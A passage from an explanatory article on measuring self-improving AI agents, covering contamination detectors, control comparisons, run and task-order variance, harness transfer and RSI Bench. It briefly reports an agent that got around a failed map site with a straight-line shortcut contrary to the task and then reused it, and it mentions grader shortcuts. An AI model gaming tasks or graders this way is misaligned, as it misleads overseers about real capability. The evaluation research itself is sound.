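Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers, so the model never has to reproduce the question or a reference solution. It can learn to answer the question perfectly without assigning either text a higher probability. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on some test questions changed the model's behaviour on them, but detectors based on probability did no better at picking them out.

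Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, looked for a different sign. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model settle on one way of solving a problem, and they expected this to be stronger for problems it had trained on. Their method, Self-Critique, tests whether the model can move away from its first solution:

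1. Ask the model the question and record its entropy at each word, a measure of how uncertain it is about what comes next.
2. Show the model its answer, ask for a different solution and record the entropy again.
3. Compare the two sequences, with a penalty if the answers differ in length. If they are very similar, flag the question as one the model may have trained on.

To test Self-Critique, the researchers added half of the questions from two years of AIME to a large set of training problems. They also trained models on two kinds of logic puzzle, K&K and SAT. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random contaminated question than to a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Self-Critique averaged 0.70 on a Qwen model and 0.64 on a DeepSeek model, while existing methods averaged between 0.42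 and 0.59. The AIME results are imprecise because each year has only 30 questions. An AUC of 0.72 from 15 contaminated and 15 clean questions has a standard error of about 0.09.

Later tests of Self-Critique have been less favourable. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUC of 0.51 across eight models trained with reinforcement learning. Four of these tests used the same starting models and types of puzzle as the original set-up, so they allow a direct comparison.

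| Starting model and puzzle | AUC reported by Tao and colleagues | AUC reported by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, K&K | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K&K | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, SAT | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAT | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Both groups also trained their own models, so training differences may explain some of the gap. Self-Critique did better in two of Zhang and colleagues' other tests, with an AUC of 0.75 on mathematics questions from another model's training data and 0.65 on questions used to train a model on a stronger model's answers. But an auditor can't know in advance which kind of model they are checking.

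The rival method, Min-kNN Distance, has the model answer a question 32 times and measures how similar the closest answers are. Very similar answers suggest that the model trained on the question. The average AUC over the same eight models was 0.70. Rewording the questions hardly changed the result in the one set-up where the researchers tried it. This insensitivity to wording helps catch paraphrased leaks, but it also means the detector may flag a test question because the model trained legitimately on a similar one.

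To detect leaked questions, *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's internal activity changes when key information is removed from a question. Its best reported AUC was 0.80. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of clean questions, the detector caught 46% of the contaminated ones. At those rates, if five questions in a 100-question test had leaked, it would flag about seven questions, and only about two of those would be real leaks. The rates are rough because each model's evaluation used only 30 contaminated and 30 clean questions.

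Another problem with the comparison is that the contaminated questions came from each model's training set, while all the clean ones came from AIME 2026, so a detector might pick up differences between the two sources instead of signs of training. *Excess Separability* warns that some detectors score well on sets that a program could separate without using the model. It cites one published probe of internal activity that avoided splitting the questions by date. That probe's AUC was only 0.54 for items the model had seen once and 0.52 for items it had seen twice.

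At this accuracy, a probe can't prove whether a run had leakage. If it flags far more test questions than comparable questions that were certainly not in the training data, the auditor has good reason to ask for that data and search it.

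## Measuring how much improvement is left

Suppose the auditor finds no sign of a leak in the company's run. The frozen agent fixed 30 of the 50 held-out bugs and the starting version fixed 20, so the agent is probably better at new bugs. But the loop may not have caused all ten extra fixes. The supplier of the language model may have updated it between the two tests, or the new agent may make more attempts at each bug. Six comparisons help rule out such explanations.

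| Comparison | What the company runs | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | The version from before the first update, on the same 50 bugs | Test bugs that are easier than the training bugs |
| Agent that never updates | A copy that works through the same tasks at the same time, with updates off | Changes in the model, tools or tasks during the run |
| New state switched off | The evolved agent without its new skills and memory | Gains that don't come from what the agent learned |
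| Equal computing budget | The starting agent with as many attempts or tokens as the evolved one | Gains from extra attempts |
| Repeated runs | The whole evolution again from the start, several times | One lucky run |
| Shuffled task order | The evolution with the same tasks in other orders | An order that happens to help |

Measuring how much evolution improved an agent requires running its unevolved version on the same tasks. In *DarwinX* (2026), an evolved agent passed 28 of 41 held-out terminal tasks, more than any of the off-the-shelf agents that took the same test, but that comparison doesn't show how much evolution added to its score.

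### Checking that the gain comes from what the agent learned

*Beyond Endpoint Performance*, from September 2026, combines the starting agent, a never-updating agent and a switched-off state. Its benchmark, EvoPathBench, consists of trading tasks built from real and simulated market data. An agent works through five learning episodes and may update its memory or skills after each one. The researchers test a frozen copy on held-out episodes before the first learning episode and after each of the five, while the language model and tools stay the same. They then calculate two differences:

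capability evolution gain = score of evolved agent − score of never-updating agent

state-use effect = score of evolved agent − its score with the new state switched off

The study's test of forgetting shows why the never-updating agent is needed. Agents practised one kind of task, then three other kinds, and then retook the test on the first kind. The never-updating agent scored lower on the retest in 23.6% of cases, although it had learned nothing to forget. If the researchers had compared each agent only with its own earlier score, they would have mistaken these chance drops for forgetting. SkillOpt's score dropped less often, in 20.8% of cases, but its drops were larger, so its average loss was 1.45, against 0.93 for the never-updating agent.

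The table shows held-out results for five of the nine methods after the last update. In the episodes with changed conditions, the agent sees the market data in a different form or trades against different opponents.

| Method | Gain on similar episodes | Gain under changed conditions | State-use effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
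| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | 0.01 |
| Memory of rules from single episodes | −0.46 | −0.17 | −0.21 |

Only three of the nine methods beat the never-updating agent on both kinds of episode. When the researchers reversed a rule the agents had learned, no method reliably adapted.

The model and tools never change, so switching off the new state should turn the evolved agent back into the never-updating one, and the two measures should roughly agree. They do for SkillBoost, which is good evidence that its skills caused the gain. SkillOpt's two gains average about 0.25 if both kinds of episode count equally, but switching off its skill made almost no difference. That part of its gain may well be chance.

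The switched-off state is more informative when several things changed during a run. If the company's evolved agent still fixes 28 bugs without its instruction file, most of the improvement came from another change, such as the engineer raising the retry limit from three to ten. The company can also switch off one skill at a time to find out which ones help.

SkillBoost's lead had a price. It used about 121 million tokens across learning, validation and execution, against 34 million for the never-updating agent.

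### Giving the starting agent the same budget

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether evolving a harness achieves more than spending the same effort on extra attempts. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and allowed every method five attempts per task:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the starting harness and submits one.
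- Sequential refinement also keeps the starting harness, but each attempt builds on a summary of the previous one.
- Harness evolution attempts all the tasks, rewrites the shared harness and repeats.
- Harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task.

The table shows scores in percent, averaged over the three models and two runs. Pass@1 is the average success rate for one attempt per task, and pass@5 is the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts.

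| Method | No unit tests, pass@1 | With unit tests, pass@1 | With unit tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | not reported |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Harness evolution guided by unit tests raised pass@1 by only 2.1 points, on the same tasks it had learned from. Parallel sampling reached 82.0 without changing the harness. The 12-point gap between them overstates the difference, because parallel sampling used the unit tests to pick a successful attempt from five, while the evolved harness had one attempt. On pass@5, the gap is 3 points.

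The results without unit tests are closer to ordinary use, where nobody can check a new answer in advance. In those runs the model picked the attempt it judged best, and parallel sampling still gained 4.1 points while evolution lost 0.8. However, comparing them at an equal budget on 89 tasks is somewhat unfair to evolution, because parallel sampling costs five times as much on every future task, while a company pays for an evolved harness once and can use it on thousands of bugs.

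Wang and colleagues then split the benchmark into 45 training, 10 validation and 34 test tasks. The average score on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. With two runs of each of the 34 tasks, the gain and the loss each amount to about one attempt.

A test of 34 tasks can't rule out a moderate gain. If a fifth of the tasks change result between versions, the standard error for one model is 7.7 points. Averaging three models and two runs would reduce it to about 3 points at best, so a true gain of 6 points could have gone unnoticed. The validation set was even smaller, and a loop that chooses between harnesses on ten tasks may discard a better one by chance.

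Wang and colleagues attribute the flat result to severe overfitting. Their numbers give this limited support, since evolution had raised scores on the practice tasks by only about 2 points, leaving little gain to lose. They also suggest that the remaining failures may come from the model rather than the harness. A shell tool and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that models can solve.

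Changing the harness did help a lot on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. Scores depend on how efficiently the agent acts compared with people. The experiment compared agents that could rewrite their own memory, skills and tools with agents that had a fixed harness and the same budget of actions. On 25 games, the average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The gains were smaller on five long simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, where Opus 4.8 went from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8.

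The agents revised the harness for each game while playing it, so these scores measure adaptation to a single task, not whether tools written for one game would help in another. That adaptation may be all that matters for an agent that will spend days on one long problem.

### Repeating the run and shuffling the tasks

A score can differ from one run to the next for two reasons, which Zeng and colleagues separate as

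variance of a score = σ² + τ²

where σ is the spread when the same frozen agent takes the test again, and τ is the spread in true ability between agents from separate runs of the same loop. In their experiments σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points and τ from 0 to 12.3.

If the company only wants to know whether this agent is better, it can test the same frozen copy again. To claim that the loop works, the company has to run the whole evolution again, because another run may produce a much worse agent. Comparing two methods takes even more runs. Zeng and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of 3.4 points takes about five runs of each method on SpreadsheetBench and 19 on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. With one run per method on Terminal-Bench, the best of four methods ranks first only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

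In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (August 2026), Ye, Li and colleagues tested both repeated runs and task order. They gave agents streams of web-browsing tasks and scored each task before the agent learned from it. They tested two methods. ReasoningBank stores lessons from successes and failures and looks up the relevant ones for each new task, while Agent Workflow Memory saves the steps of successful attempts. They used GPT-5-mini for both the agent and the memory, and ran each setting three times.

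On the 812 tasks of WebArena, the agent without memory passed 54.8%. ReasoningBank passed 56.3% in the benchmark's default order, a gain of 1.5 points. A difference that large would arise by chance about 23% of the time (p = 0.23). With six runs of each, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07, which is still inconclusive.

The order of the tasks mattered more. Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena tasks in two ways, and ReasoningBank fell to 49.8% and 50.7%, on average 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Agent Workflow Memory fell to 49.1% and 49.8%. The default order tends to run from easy to hard, so an agent can collect sound lessons early and use them later. An agent without memory gains nothing from this order, so it favours the memory methods being tested.

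The agent can also keep reusing bad early lessons. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated travel times from straight-line distances, even though the task was to use the website's route planner. This sometimes produced the right answer, so the agent saved the trick and reused it. The earlier the trick appeared in a run, the more often the agent retrieved it. Giving the memory writer the scoring rules, error messages and clearer instructions raised one of the shuffled results from 49.8% to 52.7%, which was still below the score of the agent without memory.

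The order effect did not hold on VisualWebArena, a similar benchmark that involves images, where ReasoningBank scored slightly higher in both shuffled orders than in the default one. Ye and colleagues also report that memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases, but three runs give a poor estimate of variation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it increased in only 5 of 12 cases. There is firmer evidence that runs differ a lot with or without memory. On the GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs were 7.8 points apart for ReasoningBank and 4.4 points apart for the agent without memory.

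### Repairing old failures and solving new tasks

In the October 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, agents that learned only from failure solved some tasks they had failed before but rarely improved on new ones. The study covered ten models, four environments and three methods, which evolved memory, skills or a harness. For each model, the researchers chose tasks that it had failed three times in a row. The agent worked through these tasks without seeing scores or correct answers. After each update, it retried once the tasks that update was based on.

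On four websites from WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of WebArena, between 3.5% and 15.4% of the retries succeeded, but most agents finished at or below their starting score on the held-out tasks. On the Reddit site, one Qwen3.5 model recovered 11.1% of its failed tasks while its held-out score fell from 55.6% to 48.1% (from 15 to 13 of 27 tasks). Results on WebShop, a simulated online shop, were more mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 31.1 to 23.8 with an evolved harness, but Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 21.6 to 32.2 with evolved skills. Extending the stream to 800 household tasks produced no lasting gains.

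Some of the repairs may be luck. An agent that can solve a task one time in ten will fail it four times in a row about two-thirds of the time, and it still has a 10% chance on the next try without having learned anything. Zhao and colleagues compared agents with and without lessons in a follow-up on five set-ups, but the recovery rates above lack that comparison. The evidence that failure-only lessons rarely transfer is therefore stronger than the evidence that they repair old failures.

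On all four websites, Qwen3.5-27B reached its highest final held-out score when it learned from successful attempts at tasks it could already solve. Those tasks were also easier, which may partly explain the result. The result fits what Ye and colleagues found about starting with easy tasks.

### Why some held-out gains survive

Other studies, including EvoSkill v2 and Anthropic's August 2026 study, report gains on tasks that the loop never used. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness evolved with GPT-5.4 also helped a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score on held-out tasks rose from 70.2% to 73.6%.

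Some gains also carry over to other benchmarks. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) evolved harnesses for Claude Opus 4.8 under a limit on how many edits the evolver could combine. Before the loop scored any edits, an LLM critic rejected those that mentioned particular tasks or answers. A harness evolved on Terminal-Bench gained 6.0 points there and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, which the loop had never used. Another, evolved on engineering design tasks, gained 4.9 points on those tasks and 4.3 on a separate engineering benchmark.

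*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learned harnesses from three attempts at each of 100 software tasks, then froze them and tested them on two other benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. Scores rose by 1.1 to 7.9 points in all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The combinations with the two highest final scores gained 3.2 and 5.6 points, but the 95% ranges for both gains include zero. The consistent rise across combinations is better evidence than either gain alone, although the combinations share test tasks and so are not independent.

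A clean test can also show almost no change. In *RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests scientific research agents, one agent's average score went from 0.505 to 0.509 after evolution, well within the measurement error.

How good the agent is at the start explains part of the disagreement. Let p be the starting pass rate, r the share of failed tasks that the new version fixes, and q the share of passed tasks that it breaks. Then

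gain = (1 − p)r − pq

Suppose the company's new version fixed 13 of the 30 bugs that the old version had failed to fix, but failed on 3 of the 20 that the old version had fixed. That gives r = 0.43, q = 0.15 and a gain of 20 points. With the same r and q, an agent that starts at 75% gains nothing, because it has fewer failures to fix and more successes to break. Ye and colleagues' results fit this pattern. ReasoningBank had reported a rise from 46.7% to 53.9%, but the newer agent already passed about 55% without any memory. An agent that starts with a high score can still improve, as one TransHarness agent did when it went from 89.9% to 95.5%.

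The number and variety of training tasks may matter too. TransHarness lowered the score on DeepSWE by 3.2 points when it learned from 25 tasks and by 2.4 with 50, but raised it by 1.2 with 75 and 3.2 with 100. The individual differences are small enough to be noise, so it is uncertain how many tasks are needed before the score improves. Wang and colleagues had only 45 training tasks. To get more variety, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every batch of training tasks from five benchmarks.

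The form of a lesson also affects whether it transfers. TransHarness prompts the agent to check its work against the current task's requirements. When the researchers replaced these prompts with fixed corrections, the DeepSWE score fell from 76.4% to 65.5%, below the starting harness's 73.2%. *Harmony Harness* (2026) keeps general lessons separate from benchmark-specific ones and loads only the general ones on a new benchmark. Its score on one security benchmark rose from 46.7 to 70.0, while the score of a rival method without this separation fell to 36.7.

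The most important factor is probably how much the training and test tasks have in common. Spreadsheet tasks from one benchmark share conventions that an agent can learn once and reuse, and so do GDPevo's business tasks. Terminal-Bench tasks have much less in common. The company's bugs all come from its own code, so the company has better reason to expect a gain on next month's bugs than on another company's.

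Some of the reported gains may still shrink. Most of them come from papers that introduce a method, while most of the flat results come from researchers re-testing other people's methods. For example, RRSI gained only 0.3 points on DeepSWE in the TransHarness comparison. Some gains may also come from grader shortcuts like those Zeng and colleagues found, which a held-out test can't detect.

### RSI Bench

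A hidden test can also measure how well agents do the research that would improve later AI systems. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, published by Scale AI on 2 December, describe 45 tasks from AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model run faster. The agent gets a working baseline, a fixed time limit of up to 12 hours on an H100 GPU, and a validation script that it can run as often as it likes. Only its final submission goes into a clean environment, where the evaluator scores it on a test that the agent never sees. The score is

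share of gap closed = (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

On one task the baseline solves 11% of problems, so an agent that reaches 74% closes 71% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Results below the baseline count as negative. Each of 13 models attempted every task three times, and the reported score is the average, which limits the effect of one lucky attempt.

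The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. The best possible result is a theoretical limit such as 100% accuracy, which may be out of reach, so the remaining 70% may not all be achievable.

Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them, has not arrived. The benchmark measures skills they think such a process would need, but it does not run the process itself or set a score at which self-improvement would begin. The clearest weakness is in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, where no model closed more than 6.2% of the gap on average. But overall scores are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.
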